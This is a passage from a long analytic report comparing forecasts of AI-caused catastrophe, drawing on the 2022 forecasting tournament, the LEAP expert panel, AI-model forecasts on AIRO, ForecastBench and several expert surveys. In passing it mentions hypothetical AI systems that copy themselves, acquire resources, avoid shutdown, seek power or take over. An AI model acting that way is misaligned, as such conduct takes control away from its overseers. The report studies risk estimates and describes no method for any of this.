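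The forecast about 60% of humanity is therefore closer to the one about a tenth. Since a toll of at least 10% can't be less likely than one of at least 60%, consistent medians for an AI-caused catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity would be at least 1% for the skeptics and 32% for the concerned. The skeptics' figure for mass death was eight times their figure for existential catastrophe, while for the concerned it was only 1.6 times as high. Like Yudkowsky on Manifold, the concerned seem to expect that an AI able to kill most people would usually go on to kill the rest.

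### A disagreement about dates

The most surprising row in the table is on AI outperforming people, where the two sides almost agreed. They disagreed much more about when AI would dominate humans at least as thoroughly as humans dominated other species in 2023, with median forecasts 405 years apart. Some skeptics expected a long tail of tasks that would still need people, and thought an AI would need strong physical abilities as well as mental ones to do great harm.

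The skeptics' median date of 2450 was probably a way of placing the event beyond any future they could picture, rather than a detailed view of the 25th century. They still gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, the loss of half the population or a collapse in well-being within the next thousand years. If that risk were spread evenly, a little over two percentage points would fall before 2100. This is close to the superforecasters' 2.13% in the tournament, although the outcomes are not the same. The concerned group's total was only a third higher, but that group put most of its risk in this century.

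### What would have changed their minds

The participants and organizers proposed about 250 "cruxes", meaning events by 2030 that would change someone's estimate for 2100. One of the best was whether METR (an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities) or a similar group would find that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

The skeptics said such a finding would raise their estimate about tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, but they gave it only about a 1% chance. Their expected increase was therefore 1% of 0.9 percentage points, or about 0.009 points. The concerned would become less worried if 2030 came without such a finding, because years of progress would have passed without evidence of the danger. The organizers calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 points to about 21.5 on average.

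Other cruxes mattered mainly to one side. The concerned group would have learned most from developments in alignment research and from a declared war between major powers lasting at least a year. They thought such a war would speed up investment in AI. The skeptics looked for evidence in new lethal technologies or in AI systems caught seeking power in harmful ways. Neither group expected to learn much from AI's economic effects in the next few years or from most of the usual milestones of AI progress.

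Both groups also expected to learn a lot from whether their own peers changed their minds. That makes sense if the peers respond to evidence. But if each member waits for the others to change their minds first, a group's opinion could stay the same long after the evidence has changed.

These differences arose from different starting points. The skeptics began from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned began from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. The concerned also trusted multi-step theoretical arguments more than the skeptics did, and readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary disagreed about how to interpret this. One reader thought the concerned needed longer arguments only because they were predicting a break with the past. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever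 the reason for making them, and that the concerned group's argument had failed to persuade people chosen for their good judgment.

The reply has some force, but counting the steps in an argument can favor either side. The concerned group described human survival as the outcome that requires many things to go right, and on that description it is the skeptics' argument that has many steps.

### Who was right about the next three years

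In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute checked the tournament's forecasts on 38 questions that had been answered by then, and published the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were about equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, but individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat either a rule that continued the existing trend or one that assumed no change. The no-change rule did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen.

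Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so than experts. The table shows the probability each group had assigned to the results that AI systems later achieved.

| Test | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
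| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

The median superforecaster had expected the Olympiad gold in 2035 and the median expert in 2030.

The experts' better record on AI may reflect a tendency to expect rapid change in whatever they study, rather than deeper knowledge. Both groups expected too much progress in climate technology, and the experts' errors were larger. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters predicted $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts also expected machines to capture about twice as much carbon dioxide from the air as the superforecasters expected, and both forecasts were far too high.

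The four AI results still favor the experts. Each was two to four times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. The results are far from independent, because faster progress in AI raises all four scores at once. If they were independent, they would together favor the experts by about 65 to 1, but their combined weight is much closer to that of a single result.

### From mathematics scores to mass death

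A forecaster who is right about a mathematics benchmark may still be wrong about a catastrophe. The institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of long-range risk. The correlations were all close to zero, so the comparison gives no reason to favour either group's catastrophe forecasts on the basis of general forecasting skill.

A more specific argument does suggest that the superforecasters' figure is too low. The *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that, in an exit survey, they gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070. The survey defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labor, or an equally profound change. Those who answered put the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 at 0.225% overall, but at 1% if AGI arrives by 2070.

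Someone who accepts this 1% but now considers AGI by 2070 almost certain would have to raise the overall extinction estimate more than fourfold to be consistent. The same increase would take the superforecasters' catastrophe forecast from 2.13% to between 9 and 10%, not far from the AI experts' 12%. The calculation is rough, because nobody asked for the chance of a catastrophe given AGI, and some catastrophes, such as a nuclear war that starts with an AI's false alarm, don't need AGI.

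The skeptics in the 2023 follow-up gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in nearly all fields by 2100, but only a 0.12% chance of existential catastrophe. They thought catastrophe was very unlikely even if AI became that capable. Faster progress should probably raise the superforecasters' estimate somewhat, but it doesn't show whether people would lose control of capable systems, or how many would die if they did.

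The next large set of questions resolves in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom has declared that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%. If no catastrophe has happened by then, that would be almost no evidence about which group forecasts better, because superforecasters gave that outcome a 99.99% chance and AI experts 99.65%.

### Experts or superforecasters

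People who use the tournament's figures often have to choose between the experts' forecasts and the superforecasters'. Clancy estimated whether the benefits of faster science outweigh the danger of engineered pandemics, and found that the answer could depend on which group's forecasts were used. The experts' forecasts implied a yearly extinction risk 140 times the superforecasters'. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters.

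One reason to do so is that many experts on a danger entered the field because they were already worried about it. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The background material for the AI question also listed seven earlier estimates of the risk, four of which were 5%, and some participants may have been reluctant to stray far from them.

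Selection affected the superforecasters as well. When Karger was recruiting, three of them declined because they thought the experts were wrong about the risks, so those who joined may have been more worried than superforecasters in general. The most alarmed experts, meanwhile, may have been too busy trying to prevent a disaster to spend weeks on forecasts. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the truth could lie outside the range of both groups, which is a good reason not to treat the average of 2% and 12% as a safe compromise.

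Another argument for the lower figures is that the participants who best predicted other people's forecasts, a measure called reciprocal scoring, also gave lower estimates of risk. Among AI experts, the top fifth by this measure put an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 at 3%, a quarter of the median for all AI experts. But that fifth was probably only a handful of people. The superforecasters also outscored the experts only at predicting other superforecasters. They belong to a small community that has spent years discussing forecasts, so their higher scores may mainly reflect how well they know their colleagues.

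Forecasters with good records don't always give low estimates. Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, gave a 25% chance of an AI takeover by 2100, provided that no other catastrophe came before sufficiently advanced AI. Only 13 members answered, and a takeover need not kill a tenth of humanity. But in 2023, the Metaculus forecast weighted by track record put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe at about 6%, which is also well above the superforecasters' 2%.

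The superforecasters have shown skill on questions with frequent feedback and many precedents, but the question of an AI-caused catastrophe has neither. The experts know more about the technology, but they have no special knowledge of how governments and armies would respond to a dangerous system. Neither group's estimate is therefore a sufficient reason to ignore the other's. Both groups' estimates date from October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, which is a good reason to give more weight to the panel that the same institute ran in 2026.

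An experiment with the public gives another reason to doubt estimates of small probabilities. When asked directly, people recruited online gave a median of 2% for extinction by AI before 2100, between the medians of the two groups in the tournament. When the researchers first showed people from the same sample the odds of various rare events, the median fell to one in 30 million. Some respondents apparently picked the lowest number on the list, because when the researchers removed the rarest events, they picked the lowest number that remained. Superforecasters are more used to probabilities and would probably shift much less, but at the time of the interview the institute had not tried the experiment on them or on the experts.

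## The same question put to experts and to AI models in 2026

In May and June 2026, experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel, LEAP, estimated the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100. Their median was 5%, between the superforecasters' 2% and the AI experts' 12% in the 2022 tournament. The institute asked four leading AI models the same question in September, and their median was 12.3%.

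### Who is on the panel

LEAP began in June 2025 and sends its members a new survey about once a month. It recruited 339 experts of the kind policymakers would consult, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). The experts include 119 people who work on AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions.

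The LEAP panel is broader than the tournament's group of AI specialists, so its lower figure for 2100 doesn't show that experts have become less worried. The difference probably comes more from how the two groups were recruited than from their mix of professions, since Murphy and colleagues found that computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists made much the same forecasts about AI progress. The tournament was about existential risk and probably attracted people who already worried about it, while LEAP recruited people for their standing in their fields.

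A standing panel has a clear advantage over Metaculus, where newcomers can move a median without anyone changing their mind. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, argues that questioning the same people repeatedly can help separate real changes of opinion from noise. The catastrophe forecasts will gain this benefit only when the institute repeats the questions.

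The panel's weakness is that its members spend enough time on each question to report an opinion, but not enough to work one out. In the first three surveys, the median expert took 44 minutes to answer about six questions, or roughly seven minutes for each. More time might not have changed LEAP's medians much, though, since months of debate in the tournament changed few minds.

### Slow and rapid progress

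The catastrophe questions were in the ninth survey, which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026. Panelists forecast the risk overall and under two assumptions about how fast AI will improve by 2030. The table gives the experts' medians for an AI-caused catastrophe.

| By the end of | Overall | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.3% | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 2% | 1% | 5% |
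| 2100 | 5% | 2% | 10% |

For a global catastrophe from any cause, the median expert gave 4.2% by 2050 and 10% by 2100.

The Forecasting Research Institute says that rapid progress increases the risk roughly fivefold, which fits the figures for 2050 and 2100. By 2030 the ratio is more than twelve to one, although the difference is less than one percentage point. The speed of progress made much less difference to forecasts of everyday harm. The experts' median forecast of the cybercrime losses that Americans will report to the FBI in 2031 was $46 billion under slow progress and $70 billion, about 50% more, under rapid progress.

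In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks. LEAP gave its panelists more concrete descriptions in 2025. Under slow progress, AI could review a scientific literature as well as a capable doctoral student and do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day, but it would rarely find new solutions to hard problems. Household robots could load a dishwasher, slowly and with occasional help. Under rapid progress, AI would write novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, finish years of research in days or weeks, and develop new cancer treatments on its own.

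By late 2026, AI had already surpassed the slow scenario in mathematics and programming, but robots were still far short of the rapid scenario. The column for the slow scenario therefore deserves less weight now than it did in June.

Optimists and pessimists on the panel both thought speed was dangerous because it would give governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to come first and to push governments into requiring safeguards.

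The panel's own forecasts only modestly support this hope. The experts gave a 62% chance of a much smaller event, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, by 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70% and the median member of the public 35%. If the event does happen by 2050, the experts' median date is 2035, with a one-in-four chance that it comes by 2031. Multiplying the experts' figures gives about a 31% chance of such an event by 2035 and 16% by 2031, so by their estimates the world will probably reach 2035 without a warning of this size.

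A smaller disaster that serves as a warning might also lead to the wrong precautions. Panelists most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems. Fewer expected it to come from transport accidents or the deliberate use of AI as a weapon. A power failure that killed hundreds of people would probably lead to rules about power grids, which would do little to stop someone from using AI to design a pathogen.

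But governments may act before a disaster. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On June 12, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The order didn't count as a restriction on initial release, because Anthropic had already released the models, but it was quicker and more forceful than many panelists seem to have expected. Those who predicted a late restriction had argued that companies would hold back dangerous models voluntarily and that governments usually regulate products only after release.

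Any AI-caused catastrophe would also count as one of the smaller events. The experts put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 at 2% and the chance of at least one of the smaller events at 62%. This suggests that if one of the smaller events happens by 2050, the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by then is about one in thirty.

### AI's share of the danger

The institute also calculated AI's share of each panelist's estimate of total catastrophic risk. For the median expert, the share by 2100 was 67% under rapid progress and about 30% under slow progress.

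The experts' forecasts for 2100 imply a risk of about 5 percentage points from causes other than AI, such as pandemics and nuclear war, whether AI progress is rapid or slow. Under rapid progress, their medians were 15% for a catastrophe from any cause and 10% for one from AI, a difference of 5 points. Under slow progress, the 2% from AI is about 30% of the total, so the total is a little under 7% and other causes again account for about 5 points. The overall forecasts, 10% for any cause and 5% for AI, also differ by 5 points.

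The experts seem to treat AI as an extra danger that leaves the older ones much as they were. That is a little surprising, since a technology that can develop cancer treatments should also help stop pandemics, and one that gives governments less time to adapt could make wars more likely. Perhaps the panelists thought these effects would cancel out, or didn't think about them in seven minutes. The match may also be partly luck, because the medians may come from different people.

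### A vote share reported as a probability

Combining the slow and rapid forecasts requires the probability of each scenario, which LEAP's first survey seemed to provide. Murphy and colleagues reported that the average expert gave rapid progress by 2030 a 23% chance, slow progress a 28% chance, and a moderate scenario the rest.

In November 2025, readers pointed out that the survey had asked what percentage of LEAP's panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened, rather than how probable each scenario was. The two figures can be quite different.

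Suppose a panelist thinks there is a 20% chance of rapid progress. If it happens, she expects 90% of the panel to recognize it, and if it doesn't, she expects 10% to choose "rapid" anyway. The average vote share she should expect is

0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26%

Her actual figure is 20%, but LEAP scored the answers by squared error, which makes 26% her best answer. Under absolute error, her best answer would have been 10%, the vote share she considers most likely.

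Few people would work this out while answering a survey, and one superforecaster on the panel admitted misreading the question. The published average therefore probably mixes predicted vote shares with ordinary probabilities, and nobody can now separate them.

A critic also objected that the list had no option below slow progress, which already seemed very ambitious for 2030. If the slowest scenario includes robots that load dishwashers, respondents may take that much progress for granted. A member of the LEAP team replied that "best match" also covers worlds with less progress than the slow scenario, and that some panelists thought AI had already reached that scenario.

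The institute asked about votes because people in 2030 may still disagree about which scenario came true, but it can count how many panelists chose each one and reward the forecasters who came closest. By early December it had corrected the report, which now states that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The team argued that the mistake did not greatly affect the main findings, which seems fair, since those findings rested on many other questions.

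The ninth survey avoids the problem because respondents estimated the risk within each scenario. The dispute still matters, but only a little, to anyone who wants to weigh the scenarios, because moving ten percentage points of probability from slow to rapid progress adds 0.8 points to the risk by 2100. If the true average probability of rapid progress were 10% or 35% instead of 23%, the total risk would change by about one point.

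### Forecasts by four AI models

The institute launched AIRO, its dashboard of forecasts by AI models, on September 11, 2026. It uses the four eligible models that score highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and includes at most one model from each family. At launch, these were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro, and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.

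In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each model chooses its own web searches, reads the results and submits its probabilities with a short rationale and a list of its main sources. The institute repeats the process every week and publishes the median, which for four forecasts is the average of the middle two. The table compares the September 10 forecasts with those of LEAP's experts.

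| Event | AI models | LEAP experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI-caused catastrophe within 12 months | 0.01% | – |
| AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |
| Global catastrophe by 2050 | 8.5% | 4.2% |
| Global catastrophe by 2100 | 19% | 10% |

The models' forecasts were higher than the experts' throughout, and most of the difference is in the forecasts of AI risk. Subtracting the forecasts for AI-caused catastrophe from those for catastrophe from any cause leaves 2.5 percentage points of other risk by 2050 for the models and 2.2 for the experts. By 2100, the figures are 6.7 and 5 points. The two groups' forecasts are close for pandemics and nuclear war but differ by a factor of two or three for AI.

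The forecast of 0.01% for the next 12 months is remarkably low compared with the one for 2030, which implies an average of about 0.14 percentage points a year over the remaining three years and a few months. The forecasts apparently attribute very little risk to the systems that existed in September 2026 and much more to later ones.

For 2050, the individual forecasts ranged from 1.5% for Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra. The middle two average 6% and neither can be above 7.5%, so both must be at least 4.5%. Opus 5's forecast was therefore well below the other three, including the one from Fable 5.1, which is made by the same company. The narrow range of the other three could reflect either the same strong evidence or training on the same texts.

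AIRO also examines how risk relates to the speed of progress. Each model first forecast the highest score that any AI model would have on the capabilities index six months later, with a median of 176. It then forecast the risk again, assuming a higher score that it gave only a one-in-four chance of being exceeded. The Forecasting Research Institute found that this assumption raised the forecast probability of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 to 1.42 times its original level. That would raise the headline figure from 0.47% to about 0.67%.

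This is much smaller than the twelvefold difference between LEAP's scenarios for 2030, but AIRO's models were working from a smaller change. They assumed six months of somewhat faster progress, while LEAP's panelists compared an AI assistant with an AI that surpasses the best people. In both cases, the estimates were higher with faster progress. An increase of about 40% is large for a few months of better benchmark scores, which suggests that the models use such scores to predict how the following years will go.

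### How accurate AI forecasters are

The institute's main argument for taking these forecasts seriously is that AI models have become good at predicting near-term events. Its evidence is ForecastBench, a test it runs on questions whose answers are unknown when forecasters submit their predictions. Half of the questions come from data series, such as share prices and economic statistics, and half from forecasting sites and prediction markets, including Metaculus and Manifold.

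AI forecasters have improved quickly on this test. In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reported that superforecasters were still ahead, with a Brier score of 0.081 compared with 0.101 for the best model (lower is better). In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the top system, from Cassi AI, was slightly ahead of the superforecasters on market questions.

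The evidence that Cassi's system and the superforecasters are equally accurate is limited. The institute tested this and got a p-value of 0.41, meaning that a gap at least as large as the observed one would be common if they were equally accurate. Either could still be slightly more accurate than the other. The result also comes from a specific system, in which several models split a question into parts, search for news and check each other's reasoning. AIRO's models work in a different set-up, so the result doesn't apply to them directly.

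Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputed the claim a week later. *Not So Fast* mainly objects that the human scores come from a single round in July 2024, when superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers. Superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams, which makes them more accurate. The institute uses statistical extrapolation to compare their old scores with those of new AI systems, and accepts that this becomes less reliable with time. It planned a new human round for the fall of 2026.

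The questions may also favor AI. Superforecasters quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* thought AI does best where data is plentiful, as with weather, sports and finance, and worse on geopolitical questions where data is scarce. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in this dispute, but the point is relevant to forecasts of catastrophe, for which there is almost no data.

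The most serious objection is that AI forecasters may be copying people. On market questions, ForecastBench shows every participant a recent price, which combines the opinions of many human traders. Good Judgment noted that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared the scores of 527 forecasters with the score each would have earned by submitting the market price. Of these, 442 did significantly worse, and none did significantly better after the analysis corrected for the number of comparisons. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating the market.

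Dominus also compared runs of the institute's basic models with and without the market price in the prompt. The median score was 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, on an index where always answering 50% scores 50 and copying the price scores about 71. Today's best systems would surely do better, because these runs included older models and none had search tools. Still, much of the apparent skill on market questions came from the human forecast in the prompt.

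In other comparisons, the best people were slightly ahead. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus' own experiments, reports that a team of professional forecasters beat a team of the best bots in each of four quarterly contests, the last in spring 2025. Professionals still led individual bots on Metaculus' leaderboard in May 2026, and a simple extrapolation suggested that AI would catch up around June 2027. Scott Alexander, in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), expected this around January 2027, and reported that a few of the best human forecasters were no longer confident of beating the bots.

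AI is now close enough to the best human forecasters in accuracy that the gap hardly matters for a question about 2100. The larger problem, for both AI models and the tournament's superforecasters, is that skill on short-range questions may not carry over to such a distant one.

*Scalable Delphi* (2026) tested AI models on estimates closer to risk assessment. Researchers gave models the success rates of various AI agents on cybersecurity tests, left out one result and asked them to estimate it. The two leading models' estimates correlated with the actual results at 0.91 to 0.98 on all three sets of tests. This shows that models can make good use of related cases, but there are no close cases for a catastrophe that has never happened.

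### Do the models add independent evidence?

AIRO's forecasts are less useful as a second opinion because they may not be independent of earlier ones. Its models search a web that contains the results of LEAP, the tournament and Metaculus, and they probably encountered many earlier forecasts in training. Their prompts don't include a market price for catastrophe, but the models can easily find the nearest equivalent.

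The models' figures for 2050 and 2100 are more than twice as high as LEAP's, so they clearly weren't just copied from it. They are much closer to those of the AI experts in the 2022 tournament, who gave 5% by 2050 and 12% by 2100. This could be a coincidence, so the institute could check how often the tournament appears among the sources that the models list.

The models' forecasts may instead be higher because the models predict faster progress than LEAP's experts do. Under rapid progress, the experts gave 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100, which is also close to the models' forecasts. If the models give rapid progress a very high probability, their overall risk could be more than twice the experts' even if both rate rapid progress as equally dangerous. But then the models' forecast for 2030 should be closer to the experts' 1% than it is.

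A much larger survey of AI models suggests that they tend to repeat a common view. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers, without web access, for the probability that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The question had no end date and came word for word from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The models' median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the middle 90% of the researchers.

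Models from competing companies in different countries agree much more than people do, which would be unlikely if their answers were independent. Kauk concludes that the answers are "not independent judgments" and probably reflect training data, published polls and the companies' choices about how models should behave. Of the models' explanations, 18% referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. The models also agreed about the cause, with 88% of answers naming loss of control over AI and almost none naming malicious use.

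The number of models therefore says little about how much evidence they provide. If the errors of n equally accurate forecasters all have the same correlation r with one another, their average is as accurate as that of

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent forecasters. With a correlation of 0.8, which is only an illustration, four models are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters and 241 models are worth about 1.25. Adding more models would barely help. AIRO's four come from just two companies, so their errors could be even more closely related, although the low forecast from Opus 5 shows that they don't always agree.

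Some of Kauk's results are harder to explain as repetition. More expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher estimates, rising from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. Models that reasoned for longer gave nearly the same estimate but a higher worst case. More capable models might estimate the risk more accurately, perhaps because they have some information about their own abilities. They might also just have memorized more of what worried researchers have written. Kauk suggests testing whether the estimates persist when developers leave published forecasts out of the training data, which would help separate these explanations. Until someone does this, a capable model's higher estimate is a weak reason for a person to raise their own.

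AIRO uses only the models with the highest capability scores, so if this pattern holds, it selects the ones most likely to give high estimates. Its median is best treated as one well-read forecaster's opinion, to consider alongside LEAP's but not as separate confirmation of the tournament's 12%.

The weekly updates may be more useful than the level of the forecast. Unlike LEAP's experts, AI models can answer the same questions every week, and a sudden rise could show that recent news had changed their forecasts. However, newer models will replace the current four as they overtake them on the capabilities index, and a new model that tends to give higher or lower probabilities could move the median without any news. Running the old and new models side by side for a few weeks would show how much of a change came from the replacement.

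## Surveys of specialists, personal estimates, and the objection that the numbers mean little

The 272 specialists in the MIT Sloan study gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk a more than 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030, while LEAP's experts gave a 0.3% chance that AI would kill a tenth of humanity by the end of that year. Both estimates could be right, because the specialists in the MIT Sloan study were judging the chance of much smaller disasters.

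### A million deaths or $100 billion

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi survey run by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland. In a Delphi survey, experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The researchers recruited people with at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk or governance. They held three rounds, in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

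Each expert rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to September 2030. The main results are for a scenario in which companies and governments carry on as they are, without further precautions against AI risks. The table shows the five risks the experts rated most severe on average.

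| Risk | Mean chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception and weapons design, whether the harm comes from misuse, an accident or an AI system with the wrong aims. It overlaps with "weapons and cyberattacks", since an AI-assisted bioweapon would belong under both. Saeri and colleagues also warn against concluding that at least one of the 18 catastrophes is likely, because they didn't ask about that. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. But if the experts had the same few disasters in mind under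 many headings, the overall chance could be close to 21.5%, the estimate for the largest risk.

The clearest difference from LEAP's question is the death toll, since a million deaths is less than 1% of the 800 million that LEAP requires. Even if the experts had thought only of deaths, the estimates of 21.5% and 0.3% would be consistent as long as each tenfold increase in the toll made a catastrophe a little over four times less likely, which is not a steep drop.

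Saeri and colleagues gave the experts ten areas of harm to consider, so the experts were probably not thinking only of deaths. A loss of $100 billion would count on its own, and so would a global collapse of democracy. The 12.8% for false information presumably reflects the threat to democracy more than the risk of mass death.

LEAP also reported medians, while this survey reported means, which a few very worried respondents can raise. The experts' expected harm clustered around the middle level, "substantial", which meant up to 99 casualties or $100 million in losses, but they disagreed sharply about the probability of the catastrophic level.

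Another of LEAP's forecasts is harder to reconcile with the survey. LEAP's experts gave about a 16% chance that an AI-driven event would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2031. The death threshold is far lower than the survey's and the money threshold is the same, yet the MIT and Queensland experts gave a higher chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities alone. Harm to democracy or privacy could explain part of the difference, and some experts may have added up five years of losses instead of imagining a single event.

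But Saeri and colleagues' experts were probably also more worried than LEAP's. Some had volunteered, and only 20% of the 826 people whose invitations the researchers could track completed the survey. Each expert also rated the risks closest to their own work. The researchers acknowledge these biases and add that their experts have no track record as forecasters.

Scribner's Axios article about human extinction, *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), includes a chart of the survey's figures. The chart mentions "catastrophic harm" but not the $100 billion, so a reader could easily mistake 21.5% for the chance that AI kills everyone by 2030.

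### The AI Impacts survey

Journalists and researchers have much more often quoted a 2023 survey in which AI Impacts, a research group, asked 2,778 AI researchers about the future of their field. One question was about the chance that AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 people answered it, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The question had no deadline. Like a p(doom), the 5% is neither a minimum nor a maximum for the chance that AI kills at least a tenth of humanity.

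AI Impacts gave other respondents different versions of the question, which shows how much the wording matters. One version asked specifically about extinction or disempowerment through a human inability to control AI. That is only one way the broader event could happen, so it can't be more probable, but respondents gave it a higher probability, perhaps because a specific story is easier to imagine than a general category.

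The forecasts of AI progress had a similar problem. The median date was 2047 for AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 2116 for the full automation of human labor. The two events differ, but a 69-year gap is hard to justify.

The mean was only slightly lower with a limit of 100 years (14.4%) than without one (16.2%), according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). Perhaps the researchers expected nearly all of the danger to fall within a century, or paid little attention to the limit.

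The share of worried researchers depends on the question. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that about 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome if AI comes to outperform people at every task. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that the share ranged from 37.8% to 51.4% across the survey's questions. The survey is good evidence that concern is common among AI researchers, but the answers depend too much on wording for anyone to rely on the difference between 5% and 10%.

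Katja Grace, who leads the survey, wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025 that her team had run it again in 2024 and that the results were "coming soon". In November 2026, Kauk was still comparing AI models' answers with the researchers' answers from 2023. The figures people usually quote therefore predate most of the progress that has led forecasters to expect AGI earlier.

Who answers can matter even more than the wording. At a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience answered an adapted version of the question before the speakers began, and the mean was 50.5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the gap partly to self-selection, since people who choose to attend such an event are likely to be worried already.

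### The Lancet's ranking of threats

In October 2026, a commission set up by the medical journal *The Lancet* ranked 17 threats to human health this century. It placed two above the rest because they could cause extinction: nuclear war followed by famine, and the malicious use of AI, including to make biological weapons.

The commission measured health loss in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), where one DALY is a year of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death. The World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission* explains that the commission compared a plausible best and a plausible worst future for each threat from 2025 to 2100. The difference between the two is the loss that good policy could prevent.

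Another 15 threats rank below the two extinction threats but still exceed a billion preventable DALYs each, about the burden of two COVID-19 pandemics. Obesity is the largest of these, at 23.1 billion. *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity* (Dockrill, 2026) reports that the commission left out asteroids and supervolcanoes as too unlikely this century. The commission also left out "mirror life", synthetic organisms built from mirror-image molecules, because nobody has made any and it is too early to quantify the danger.

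The commission gave a 0.4% chance of extinction by AI before 2100 according to superforecasters and 3% according to AI specialists. It didn't derive these figures from its health models. Anderson (2026), in *Is The World Ending?*, traces both to the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament. They are four years old and add no support to the tournament's results, although a reader who saw them in *The Lancet* could easily mistake them for a second source. They also fit the commission's category poorly, because it covers only malicious use and the tournament asked about extinction by AI in general.

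### What named people have said

Personal estimates get more attention than surveys, but few are about the same event. The table lists some of the best-known statements, with their dates and any deadline the speaker gave.

| Person | When | Estimate | Deadline | Event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | September 2026 | Over 10% | Within a decade | AI kills all humans |
| Paul Christiano, AI safety researcher | November 2026 | "High risk" | Within three years | AI takeover |
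| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | September 2025 | 25% | – | Things go "really, really badly" |
| Yoshua Bengio, AI researcher | 2023 | 20% | – | AI "turns out catastrophic" |

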